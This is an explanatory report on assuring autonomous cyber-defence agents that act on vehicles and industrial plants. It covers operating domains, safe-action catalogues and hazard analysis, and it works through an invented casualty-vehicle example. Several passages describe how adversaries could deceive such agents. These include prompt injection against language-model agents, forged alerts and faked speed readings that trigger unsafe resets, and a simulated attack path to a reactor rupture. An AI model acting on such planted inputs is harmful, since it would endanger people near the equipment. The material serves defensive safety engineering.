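# Assuring AI agents whose cyber actions have physical effects

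## What these agents do and why their errors can injure people

A cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on computers or networks with little or no human direction. Defending agents respond to attacks on the system they protect, while attacking agents try to compromise a system as part of an authorised test, a military operation or a crime. An agent's mistake on an office network results in lost data, money or time. Some agents work on computers that run machinery, such as a truck's engine controller, a ship's control system or a water plant's pump controller, where a mistake can also wreck equipment or hurt someone. Assuring such an agent means using evidence to justify confidence that it will behave acceptably in stated conditions.

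### From a command to a physical effect

A cyber-physical system is one in which networked computers sense and control physical equipment. The hardware and software that monitor and control the equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how OT works through its basic unit, the control loop.

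A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) carries out the command and changes the process. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, with each cycle taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs this loop. In small installations it runs with hardly any human involvement.

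Suppose a defending agent on the tank's network receives an alert that the level sensor is sending suspicious traffic, and it blocks every message from that device. This is a routine network defence, but the PLC can no longer read the tank's level. If its program keeps using the last reading it received, the PLC leaves the pump running and the tank overflows, even though the agent sent the pump no command and the PLC followed its program. A more cautious program would treat the missing reading as a fault and stop the pump. That is fine for a storage tank but could be disastrous if the pump supplies cooling water.

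Hazardous processes often have a further layer of protection, the safety instrumented system. NIST describes it as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls. Some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but presumably also means a misdirected cyber action could reach the safety system.

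### Why anyone wants such an agent

The argument for letting software act alone here is mostly military. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, considers a vehicle or robot that malware has already entered. The malware may soon cut or fake the link to the remote centre that monitors the vehicle, so outside help may never arrive. Nobody on board is likely to have the skill or time to take over, and a driverless vehicle has nobody on board. If an attacker controls a car at speed or a plane in the air, the response has to come within seconds or less. On a battlefield, jamming and enforced radio silence make the isolation worse.

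These premises hold well for a drone far from its base, but less well for a water plant with a wired connection and a staffed control room. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a 2017 workshop in Prague, raises doubts even about vehicles. Two of its contributors considered platforms that have unreliable links and need accurate decisions under all conditions. They left open whether agents on these platforms were worth the extra training and certification hurdles.

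Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, are beginning to hand detection, triage and containment to agents, according to *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026). The paper adds that a wrong high-impact response can disrupt critical services.

### From a NATO study to a British programme

The Prague workshop was part of IST-152, a research group that NATO set up in 2016 to speed the development of autonomous cyber-defence agents. The group's main product was a reference architecture, a common blueprint meant to let agents from different member nations work together. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2018, revised 2019) narrowed the problem to a single vehicle, vessel or drone with at least one computer already compromised and communications intermittent or gone.

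The architecture gives the agent five functions:

- *Sensing and world-state identification* collects data from the platform and compares it with known and learned patterns. A troubling match, such as a probable compromise, starts the planning.
- *Planning and action selection* drafts one or more responses, removes whatever conflicts with the agent's goals or the platform's configuration, and adds precautionary steps.
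- *Collaboration and negotiation* consults other agents or a command centre when the agent cannot settle a question alone and a link exists.
- *Action execution* runs the plan in order and monitors whether each step finished and what it did to the surroundings, adjusting the plan if something goes wrong.
- *Learning and knowledge improvement* compares results with goals and updates what the agent knows.

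None of the five functions is a safety check separate from the agent. The planning function handles side effects, and rules of engagement allow destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where the agent resides. This limit makes sense for data but offers much less protection when the computer controls machinery, because the physical effects of its output extend beyond the computer. Kott and colleagues acknowledged that an action might still "break" the friendly computer, and that a commander would have to weigh that risk against the death or destruction an unopposed enemy could cause.

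In 2018 these agents were still a plan, and the technology for them did not exist. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, judged a battlefield version beyond the AI of the day. Britain then funded a large project that tried to build the parts, called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). *Automatic Jack* (2021), a procurement document from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, says ARCD had four years of funding to develop "self-defending, self-recovering concepts" for military platforms. The consultancy Frazer-Nash ran the track that supplied agents, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, ran the track that tested them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*.

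By the time the programme ended in March 2025, it had awarded more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). The work had begun to move beyond pure simulation. One agent was on a Dstl drone, and another was being put into a proxy of a Royal Navy ship's control system. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) records a 2024 partnership agreement between Dstl, the US defence research agency DARPA and Canada's defence department, and gives full autonomy as the research goal. The successor contract seems more modest. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes a two-year project, Autonomous Defensive Cyber, to further develop tools that help human users, or future teams of humans and AI, understand what is happening on a network.

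### Two ways to build an agent

Much of the ARCD work used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In one ARCD project, described in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a military convoy in which an automated truck follows a manned one. An attacker inside the lead vehicle's network sends false GPS messages and steers the convoy towards the wrong destination. The agents can, among other things, block messages, disconnect a module, cut its power or reset the navigation unit.

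The navigation unit rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so once the false messages have corrupted that estimate, it will reject true positions. The agents have to block the false messages first and then reset the unit.

The agents find that sequence by trying to maximize their reward, without anyone programming it in. They receive 5 points for each vehicle that arrives on time with its cargo, 4 if it arrives late with the cargo, 2 if it arrives without the cargo, and 0 if it never arrives. The scale does not account for injured drivers or struck pedestrians, so training on it cannot teach an agent to avoid such accidents unless they also stop the truck. Cheah and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary and plan to add a term for keeping the vehicle's systems available.

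*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) presents independence from prior human knowledge as a strength of reinforcement learning. But without that knowledge, the agent learns only from the simulated network and the reward, so an error in either directly affects its behaviour.

The other kind of agent runs on a large language model already trained on large amounts of text. It can read a log or a manual and propose a response without having practised on the plant. Its weaknesses are different. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in several countries note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that builders usually add randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. The model can also invent plausible falsehoods, and it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants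 instructions in text that the model reads. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Invented falsehoods will probably become less of a problem as models improve, but prompt injection looks harder to fix because a defending agent has to read material that its adversary can write.

The convoy agents choose from a short list of actions, so an assessor can at least consider what each one would do to the truck. A language-model agent with command-line access is harder to check because it can compose actions that nobody listed.

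### How an agent does harm

An agent can cause harm by acting wrongly, by failing to act, or because an adversary deceives it or takes it over.

In the convoy simulation, when the attack came from one particular GPS module, the agent wrongly disconnected a distance sensor and left the GPS module alone. The run received a score of zero, which means the vehicle never arrived. On a real road, losing a distance sensor could matter far more than missing a delivery. Attacking agents can also act on the wrong target. For example, an agent that a plant's owner uses for a test might send a live controller a command meant for a test bench.

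Failure to act includes acting too late. Dstl's guide for non-specialists, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree. So designers cannot make a defending agent safe just by restricting what it can do. If they forbid an action to prevent a wrong response, the agent cannot use that action when an attacker really is steering the truck, and if they want fewer missed attacks, they have to accept more false alarms.

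An adversary can exploit either tendency. Kott expects malware to find and destroy the agent, which leaves the platform undefended. Deceiving the agent may be easier. The convoy agents act on alerts from an intrusion detector, and Cheah and colleagues describe detectors for OT as immature, with unknown false alarm rates. Someone who can forge an alert about a healthy module can get the agent to disconnect it without further access to the vehicle. A complete takeover is worse still, because the agent already has the authority to delete software and cut connections.

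### Why office practice does not carry over

Office security teams treat unusual activity as suspect and isolate affected systems before investigating, which usually works well. If the suspicion is wrong, an employee goes without a laptop for an afternoon.

Treating rare messages as suspect can be dangerous on a vehicle, and so can isolation. Cheah and colleagues give the example of the emergency brake signal, which is always an anomaly because drivers almost never send it, but is seldom an attack. A defender that has learned to treat rare messages as suspect will do the same with this one, just when the vehicle needs to brake in an emergency. Isolating the vehicle from an intruder by filtering out engine-control messages may stop the attack, but it also removes a function that keeps the vehicle safe.

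The first line of defence in a truck is the driver, who has no security training, is busy driving and may react unpredictably when a system shuts itself off. The automatic response products that offices use cannot simply be moved to vehicles, because they typically depend on a central server, ample computing power and a guaranteed connection, and a vehicle in the field may have none of these.

### Safety, security and assurance

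Specialists in operational technology (OT) distinguish safety from security. For CISA and its partners, safety concerns whether a system that controls a dam, a chemical dose or traffic can physically harm people or property. Security is the protection of information and information systems, chiefly their confidentiality (who can read them), integrity (whether anyone has altered them) and availability (whether they work when needed).

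Safety and security goals often agree, since an intruder in the controls threatens both, but they conflict over how to respond. A security team wants to disconnect a truck's compromised engine controller at once, because every further message from it is suspect. A safety engineer wants to know how fast the truck is going and whether it can still brake. Similarly, requiring a password for an emergency stop would make it more secure, but it should not be done because it could delay the stop. An agent that has only security goals will settle such conflicts in favour of security without recognising them.

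Assurance means showing someone entitled to reject the agent that it handles these conflicts acceptably. According to Dstl, assurance guarantees nothing. Developers gather evidence from how they built the system and how it performs, and organize it into a structured argument called a safety case. They must also try to make the system fail, and Dstl suspects that anyone who finds no problems has not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely and how serious a failure would be, how many copies of the system are in use, and for how long.

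Autonomy makes assurance harder because, according to Dstl, the ability to respond to the unexpected that makes these systems valuable also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. With conventional software, engineers break a clear requirement down into precise ones and test each. The requirement for an autonomous system is often vague, and it is harder to show from individual tests that the system meets it. "Recover from the attack", for example, does not specify whether the agent may reset the navigation unit while the truck is moving.

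## Deciding which actions the agent may take, and when

A team can make a goal such as "recover from the attack" testable by writing an operating domain, which declares the assets, times, conditions and responses within which the agent may act without further approval. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. The team should write the domain before training starts, because an agent learns plans that use the actions available to it. If it can reset a navigation unit at any speed during training, it will learn plans that depend on this, and those plans will fail once someone restricts the speeds at which it may reset the unit.

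### A domain for an office network

Kang and colleagues wrote SecODD for security operations centres, and they define the domain as a set of combinations:

domain ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses. Their product is every combination of one item from each set, and the domain is the combinations the organisation authorises. A response is therefore authorised only for particular combinations of asset class, time window and data sensitivity. For example, the domain can include isolating a test laptop on an ordinary afternoon but exclude isolating the payroll server at the same moment.

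In the worked example, the agent may observe, alert, slow traffic down or isolate a single computer, but only on machines that are not in live service and outside maintenance periods. It may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. A further test can widen the domain in an emergency, so that strong signs of ransomware, together with fresh proof that the relevant software is genuine, temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server. As defined, the test applies to combinations already inside the domain, but the example uses it to admit one from outside. Where actions have physical effects, it seems safer to define emergency permissions in advance and use live evidence only to narrow them, since an attacker who can forge the evidence could otherwise widen the agent's powers.

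SecODD also has four control states, which set how freely the agent acts. In the *advisory* state it proposes and a human decides. In the *reversible automatic* state it acts alone, provided someone can undo the action within a set time, as with a quarantine that staff can lift in minutes. *High-impact automatic* covers serious actions that a human authorised in advance and must review afterwards, such as freezing the account that a critical service runs under. *Halt* suspends the agent and cuts its authority to a minimum. Alarms, human overrides and failed update checks move the agent between states. (SecODD also estimates the probability that a qualified person could intervene in time, which matters most for human approval.)

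Kang and colleagues tested the scheme by reasoning through two invented incidents, without running an agent.

### What a machine adds

Halting and rollback guarantee less on a vehicle than they do in an office. Halting the agent does not stop the vehicle, which may be halfway through a reset at the time. Rollback restores a computer's settings, but it does not undo a collision that happened while the brake controller was offline.

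A machine's domain therefore needs a fifth set, X, of the physical states in which a response is acceptable. X covers at least speed, location, people nearby and the phase of operation.

Speed is the easiest condition to measure, but it is also easy to misuse. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that chooses responses to intrusions inside a car. The paper lists 33 generic responses, from extra logging to a safe mode, and gives each one a precondition, a place where it applies, a stop condition, and its benefits and drawbacks. The preconditions mostly concern feasibility, such as whether the car has a backup sensor to switch to. A separate score for the surroundings accounts for physical danger. This score could include road conditions and nearby objects, but in the prototype it depends only on speed. It is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50, and 100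 from 75 km/h upwards.

REACT adds this score to the estimated impact of the attack. Two of its three selection methods then accept any response whose own impact is lower than the attack's, but a response's impact includes only lost availability and performance and does not depend on speed. The rule therefore allows more disruptive responses as the car goes faster, although cutting off a controller at 80 km/h is surely more dangerous than at 20. The bottom band is also too generous, because a vehicle moving at 25 km/h can kill a pedestrian. An operating domain should instead set a maximum speed for each response.

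Whether an action is safe also depends on where the vehicle is and who is near it. A vehicle can stop safely on an empty track but not on a railway crossing. Rolling half a metre during a reset is harmless in an empty field but dangerous while medics are lifting a stretcher.

*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers a useful model for taking the phase of operation into account. It describes a demonstration program, inspired by naval radar and air traffic control, with a feature-rich primary component and a simpler alternate. The software periodically restarts both from clean copies to clear out malware, following rules that each consist of an event, a condition and an action. When the primary is due for a restart, the system first switches the user to the alternate, with a countdown that the user can postpone. It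 delays restarting the alternate while someone is relying on it, since that probably means the primary is in trouble. The paper also describes keeping an important radar running even though it is likely compromised, because the ship needs it at that moment.

Whether anyone can undo the physical effect depends on both the response and the physical state. For example, a pump can safely stop at a storage tank but not in a cooling system. The team should judge reversibility for each combination of response and physical state, and use that judgement to choose the control state.

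Every condition also needs a trustworthy source of data. For example, the agent may be allowed to reset a controller only when the machine is stopped. If the speed reading travels over the network under attack, the attacker can fake a speed of zero and get the agent to reset the controller while the machine is moving. So the domain should specify which instrument determines whether each condition is met, preferably one with its own wiring, and how old its reading may be.

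### The safe-action catalogue

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an industrial site write a safe-action catalogue before it deploys an agent. Each entry lists the assets the action affects, its security benefit, its side effects on operations, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, the rollback procedure and what the audit record must contain.

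Ghanem's example of a well-defined action is "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes". A tester can run it and check whether the gateway slows down. By contrast, "block suspicious traffic" leaves the agent to decide what is suspicious, which messages to drop and for how long. It could mean dropping one packet or blocking an emergency brake signal, so testing one use doesn't show what the next will do.

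A more precise version of the vague action would block write commands from one engineering workstation to one named PLC for five minutes, after the shift supervisor approves. Stating the action this precisely shows that an engineer at that workstation could not correct the PLC during those five minutes. For this reason, Ghanem bans restrictions on write commands during a safety-critical recovery. He also bans active scanning of fragile PLCs, unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems, and any action that delays control messages beyond a set limit. Enforcing these bans takes separate engineering.

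For an agent built on a language model, the catalogue should replace the command line, so that the agent can call only the listed actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in four other countries, likewise recommends restricting such agents to an approved list of tools. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, after classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

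An attacking agent in an authorised test needs the same kind of catalogue, with extra care taken to identify the asset. If an entry identifies the test bench's controller only by its network address, and a live controller elsewhere on the site uses the same address, the agent could stop the plant while acting within its permissions.

### A vehicle carrying a casualty

Suppose an army uses an unmanned ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to an aid station three kilometres away. The vehicle is invented, but its parts are ordinary. It drives itself at up to 25 km/h while a remote operator monitors it through a radio link that sometimes drops out. Medics work close to it during loading and unloading. A navigation unit supplies its position, a laser scanner and a radar detect obstacles, and an electronic controller controls the brakes. A spring-loaded parking brake holds the vehicle even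 when that controller is off. The defending agent runs on the gateway computer that relays messages between these parts.

The table gives a first draft of the rules for six actions. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would take them from hazard analysis and tests.

| Action | Conditions that permit it | Limit and way back | Control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log more | Any speed and phase, if control messages still arrive on time; no recording of medical data | Ends after 30 minutes | Reversible automatic |
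| Block one message source | Two independent signs of false messages; the source sends no braking, steering or obstacle data; the vehicle can manage without it | Ends after 60 seconds unless the signs persist | Reversible automatic |
| Reset navigation | Vehicle standing still with the parking brake on; false source already blocked; safe place to wait | No rollback; the vehicle waits until its new position matches a second source | Advisory with a radio link, high-impact automatic without one |
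| Isolate a module | A working substitute has taken over, or the current phase does not need the module | Agent reconnects the module after a clean restart; the vehicle stops if the substitute fails | Reversible automatic for listed modules, advisory for the rest |
| Reset the brake controller | Parking brake on; level ground; nobody within 10 metres; no loading or unloading | No rollback; the vehicle stays put until the brakes pass a test | Advisory only |
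| Stop the vehicle | Signs that an attacker is affecting the route, steering or brakes; no crossing or exposed ground, unless control is already failing | The vehicle can drive on, but the casualty has lost time | High-impact automatic |

Stopping, which people tend to think of as the safe default, ranks as high-impact here and has its own conditions because it may leave a bleeding soldier on an open road.

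The actions also depend on one another. As in the convoy simulation, the agent has to block false GPS messages before it resets the navigation unit, and here it must also stop the vehicle first. The gateway has to check the conditions at every step. For example, the agent may isolate either the laser scanner or the radar only while the other is working. If it checked both permissions at the start of the mission, it could later isolate both sensors and leave the vehicle with neither. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about permissions that software checks only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Some conditions must also hold for the whole action. The parking brake has to stay on until the brake controller is working again, so the vehicle needs a lock that prevents the brake from being released.

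Both resets are advisory when the operator is reachable, in line with the agencies' advice to require human approval before system resets. When the link is down and the agent can't ask for approval, the draft allows it to reset navigation but never the brakes.

### When the domain leaves something out

Both of SecODD's invented incidents come from a gap in the domain. In one, an agent sees a critical server rename large numbers of files, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was an approved data migration, and isolating the server takes down a service that customers use. The logging, human override and rollback all pass the audit, and only the domain fails, because nobody had entered the migration in it.

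In the other incident, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong. One-time passwords depend on accurate clocks, so a burst of logins fails. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation. The human override fails here too, because the agent escalates only after it has acted.

The draft table for the casualty vehicle has the same kind of gap. A technician in a workshop might plug in a laptop to load new software onto the brake controller. The laptop is unfamiliar and sends commands that the vehicle never receives in normal use, so the agent has its two signs. The laptop supplies no braking, steering or obstacle data, and the vehicle can operate without it. This meets every condition for blocking a message source, so the agent would cut the laptop off mid-update and leave the brake controller with incomplete software. The table needs a maintenance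 phase in which the agent may only log and advise.

Kang and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the agent drops to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They would also require two independent indicators before containment and suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset. This works well in a staffed security centre. On a vehicle without a radio link, however, nobody acts while the agent is in the advisory state, so an attacker who can fake a maintenance signal or block the schedule can switch the defence off. A maintenance signal from a key switch in the workshop would be harder to fake than a network message. On the road, where no planned maintenance should be happening, the agent could keep its reversible actions when the schedule is missing.

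No team will think of every circumstance beforehand. Ghanem suggests running the agent in advisory mode first and recording which recommendations the operators accept or reject. When an operator rejects one and gives a reason such as "we were changing the brake pads", the team learns of a missing condition with almost no extra work.

### Narrow domains and useful agents

A short list of permitted actions is easier to check and may also produce a better agent. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reports that current training methods tend to work better with fewer actions. It proposes using several specialised agents instead of one that does everything, and says it is an open question which automated actions the policies of security centres would permit.

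Ghanem offers some evidence that mild actions can stop many attacks before they reach the physical process. He simulated 1,000 attacks on a small factory with 12 PLCs. With fixed controls, 24.7% of the attacks reached the physical process. Simple threshold rules cut this to 7.1% but raised 22 false alarms a day. A learning agent cut it to 3.3% with 11 false alarms a day. The agent relied mainly on closer monitoring, stricter logins, decoys and extra checks on commands, and was subject to the same bans as the other strategies. However, the simulation assumed that data from the gateways and workstations was reliable, and none of the reported metrics counted harm that the defence itself did to the process.

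The factory attack also unfolded over hours, which gave the mild actions time to work. More logging and a decoy file will not help if an attacker is steering the casualty vehicle towards a river. Ghanem himself says that a defence that never adapts is as inadequate as one that disrupts production.

Official advice tends to favour narrow permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use language-model agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to widen access in phases as evidence accumulates. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice is easy to follow at a water plant with a staffed control room, but harder on a vehicle whose operator has lost contact, where refusing the agent permission to stop is also a decision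 about the casualty's safety.

The team can measure how much a narrow domain limits the agent's ability to respond by replaying simulated attacks and counting those in which no permitted action would have helped. Some of these cases may justify adding an entry to the catalogue. Others are better solved by changing the vehicle, for instance by adding a second positioning source so that the vehicle can keep driving while the agent blocks the first.

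## Tracing how a cyber action could cause physical harm

The conditions in the casualty vehicle's draft table came mostly from common sense. Common sense is enough to identify obvious dangers, such as resetting a brake controller on a slope, but is unlikely to reveal that taking an inventory of a network could set a robotic arm swinging. Hazard analysis is a set of methods for working out such chains of events on paper. Engineers usually apply it to a machine's faults, but here they also have to apply it to the defence, treating every permitted action as a possible cause of an accident.

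### Routine commands that disturbed equipment

Earlier editions of NIST's OT guide described two ping sweeps, in which a computer sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. One sweep ran on a network that controlled robotic arms about three metres long. An arm whose controller had been on standby became active and swung 180 degrees. The other sweep, meant only to list the devices in a chip factory, froze a production system and ruined $50,000 of wafers. NIST gave no site or date for either incident, so the accounts show that a sweep can disturb equipment but not how often it does. They matter most for attacking agents, which usually map the network early in an authorised test.

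The 2008 shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia began when an engineer installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network, according to the Washington Post, which drew on a report to the US nuclear regulator. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update synchronised the data on the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data. The safety system treated the missing values as a fall in cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours.

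A defending agent that patches and restarts a suspect office computer would do much the same as that engineer. The cautious design at Hatch led to the loss of two days of electricity, but the same design could make the casualty vehicle stop in the wrong place.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces an accident back to its possible causes. Engineers write the accident at the top and the conditions that could produce it underneath. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough. Engineers break down each condition in the same way until they reach causes they see no point in splitting further.

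For the casualty vehicle, the accident might be driving off the track into a ditch. This requires both a wrong position estimate and obstacle sensors that miss the ditch. The position estimate could be wrong because of false GPS messages, a fault in the navigation unit, or a reset that the defending agent ordered while the vehicle was moving. A conventional analysis would probably leave out the reset because it treats the defence only as a remedy.

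An event tree starts from an initiating event and follows the safety barriers in the order they would act, branching on whether each one works. Suppose the agent orders a navigation reset while the vehicle is moving. An interlock should block the order, but fails one time in 100. If it fails, the vehicle should stop automatically when it loses its position, but one time in 10 it doesn't. The obstacle sensors then miss the ditch one time in five. Multiplying these invented figures gives one accident in 5,000 such orders.

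The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. An intruder in the gateway could both fake the speed reading that the interlock relies on and alter the obstacle sensors' messages. That would leave only the automatic stop, and the risk would rise to one in 10. The agent is also most likely to order a reset when there is an intruder, so the team should calculate the risk for that case.

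### When a navigation reset is unsafe

Trees work best when accidents come from parts that fail. No part fails when an agent resets a navigation unit at the wrong moment. The agent sends the command, the gateway delivers it and the unit carries it out. Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at MIT to analyze accidents like this. STPA treats safety as a control problem. For every command, the analyst identifies when it would be unsafe for the controller to give it, withhold it, mistime it, hold it too long or cut it short.

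The team first identifies the losses to prevent. For the casualty vehicle, these are injury to anyone in or near it, a casualty arriving too late, and a wrecked vehicle. The team then names the hazards, which include moving without a valid position and standing still somewhere dangerous.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The operator can approve a reset, the agent orders it, and the gateway checks the conditions. The navigation unit restarts and reports a new position to the driving software. The agent gets information about the vehicle only through messages, such as the speed reading and the intrusion alerts. The team can then use the diagram to go through the command "reset navigation" case by case.

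| The reset is | Unsafe when | What could follow | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The vehicle is moving | It drives on without a valid position | Reset only at a standstill with the parking brake on |
| Withheld | The position is corrupt, and the agent is waiting for approval over a dead link | The vehicle goes to the wrong place or never sets off again | Let the agent act alone when the link is down |
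| Too early | The agent has not yet blocked the false source | The new position is false as well | Block the source and confirm that its messages have stopped |
| Too late | The vehicle has already left its route | It reaches a ditch or a river first | Stop the vehicle before working out how to repair navigation |
| Held too long | The unit keeps restarting or never confirms a position | The casualty lies in the open | Set a time limit and a fallback |
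| Cut short | The vehicle sets off before confirming its position | It follows a wrong position | Keep the parking brake on until a second source agrees |

The draft rule covers most of these cases, but it permits a reset only where the vehicle can wait safely. A vehicle that detects the attack on exposed ground therefore isn't allowed to reset, and it can't drive somewhere safer because it doesn't know where it is. It needs another way to navigate, such as slowly retracing the track it has just driven, using wheel rotation and the laser scanner. The draft also sets no limit on how long the vehicle can wait for its new position to match a second source.

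Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues warn in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that a backup sensor of the same type has the same physical weaknesses as the original. A second GPS receiver would probably accept the same false radio signals as the first and confirm the wrong position. Measuring wheel rotation or recognising landmarks would be a better check on position.

The last step of STPA is to identify how each unsafe command could come about. Possible causes include a forged speed reading and a delay. For example, the agent might order a reset while the vehicle is standing still, but the message could wait in a busy gateway and reach the navigation unit after the vehicle has moved off. Checking the conditions when the agent sends the order would not prevent this, so the navigation unit should also reject any order more than, say, half a second old. STPA gives no probabilities,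 and nobody can prove that the resulting list is complete, but it does cover cases in which failing to act is the hazard.

### How long a machine can go without its controller

Some resets are harmless because machinery responds much more slowly than computers. A large tanker takes minutes to change direction, so losing its controller for a second makes almost no difference.

Mertoguno and colleagues describe a defence that exploits this. Several controllers run differently compiled copies of the same program, so an input that takes over one copy will probably crash another. A protected copy receives each input slightly late. When a crash occurs, the system discards the inputs still waiting in the queue, including the malicious one, and restores the crashed controllers. This works only if

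T_crash ≤ D × T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r

Here T_crash is the time from the attack to the crash, D is the number of inputs the queue holds, and T_sc is the length of one control cycle. T_d is the longest loss of control the machine can tolerate, and T_r is the recovery time. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a queue of five inputs, the delay is 50 milliseconds, so the crash must come within that time. If recovery takes another 200 milliseconds, the machine must be able to tolerate at least 250 milliseconds without control.

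A related scheme from Columbia University restarts a controller regularly, whether or not anyone suspects an attack, so that an intruder never keeps control for long. Mertoguno and colleagues report that it was practical on an engine management unit, a drone controller and a missile launcher.

If the casualty vehicle's navigation unit takes 30 seconds to find its position again, a vehicle moving at 25 km/h will travel about 200 metres in the meantime. How much loss of control is tolerable also depends on the surroundings. Mertoguno and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can restart safely in some zones but may crash in others unless its controller is working properly.

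Quick recovery also gives attackers an opportunity. Someone who cannot take over a controller may still be able to keep it restarting by repeatedly sending the same bad input. Mertoguno and colleagues propose filtering out inputs that have already caused a crash. The casualty vehicle's team could also limit resets per hour. If the vehicle reached the limit, it would use its fallback and call for help.

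### A safety check that let the attacker in

A prescribed safety response can also give an attacker new access, as *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates on a simulated chemical plant. The method combines fault trees and event trees with an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take through a network. Each step requires some conditions and creates others.

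All three models share one list of facts, such as "this workstation is online". An attack step can therefore cause a fault, the fault can start a safety procedure, and the procedure can bring about a fact that the next attack step requires. A planning program searches for any sequence that leads from the attacker's first foothold to a chosen disaster.

The plant was a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in chemical engineering, connected to working control software on virtual machines. Podder and colleagues modelled 32 faults and about 190 safety barriers, and chose a reactor rupture as the disaster. Using only the attack graph and the fault trees, the planner found a way to cause an unwanted drop in reactor pressure, but not a rupture. When Podder and colleagues added the event trees, the planner found a 19-step path to a rupture.

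The attack path used the procedure for a failed pressure sensor, in which operators connect a normally offline engineering workstation to inspect the PLC's program. This connection gave the attacker a route to the PLC's pressure settings, while the operators could still believe that the plant had recovered normally. Podder and colleagues then carried out the attack on the test bench, and the simulated pressure rose past its limit. When the researchers isolated the workstation in the model, the path no longer worked.

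The comparison with and without event trees is weaker evidence than it seems. The planner's code allows the rupture only after an event tree is completed, so a model without event trees apparently could never have reached it, whatever the attacker did. The isolation test and the bench run are better evidence because they show that this path depends on the workstation.

The method also rests on several assumptions:

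- The attacker already has a foothold in the office network and uses only known vulnerabilities.
- The attacker can corrupt sensor data and displays but cannot change the safety procedures.
- Each procedure is a fixed sequence, and each barrier has one of two outcomes that the analyst sets in advance.
- Vulnerabilities and network settings stay the same during the analysis, so any change means running it again.
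- The numbers of computers, faults and repeated attack-and-response cycles are finite.
- Experts make sure that all three models use the same terms for the same facts.

The planner reports whether a disaster is reachable but does not estimate how likely it is. It solved the plant model in 0.8 seconds, but doubling the path length made the search take about eight times as long.

A learning agent breaks the third assumption because it does not follow a fixed procedure. A team could instead model every entry in the agent's safe-action catalogue as a possible response, with the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. That is feasible for the six actions in the casualty vehicle's table, but not for a language-model agent that writes its own commands.

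The navigation reset shows why tracing the effects of an action would be worth doing. A navigation unit like the convoy's checks new positions against an estimate. A reset discards that estimate, so the unit can't make this check for a while. If the unit keeps rejecting an attacker's false positions, the attacker might forge an alert to get the agent to reset it. Blocking the known false source does not help if the attacker has a second one ready. After a reset, the unit should take its starting position from a trusted source, such as the last position it confirmed before the attack.

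### When acting beats waiting

Removing the hazards does not settle how sure the agent should be before it acts. Kott admits that weighing the harm the agent might cause against the losses from inaction is not a fully comforting answer. Decision theory at least makes this tradeoff explicit.

Let p be the probability that an attack is real. Acting on a false alarm costs L_false, and failing to act on a real attack costs L_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L_false, and the expected loss from waiting is p × L_miss. Acting is better when

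p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

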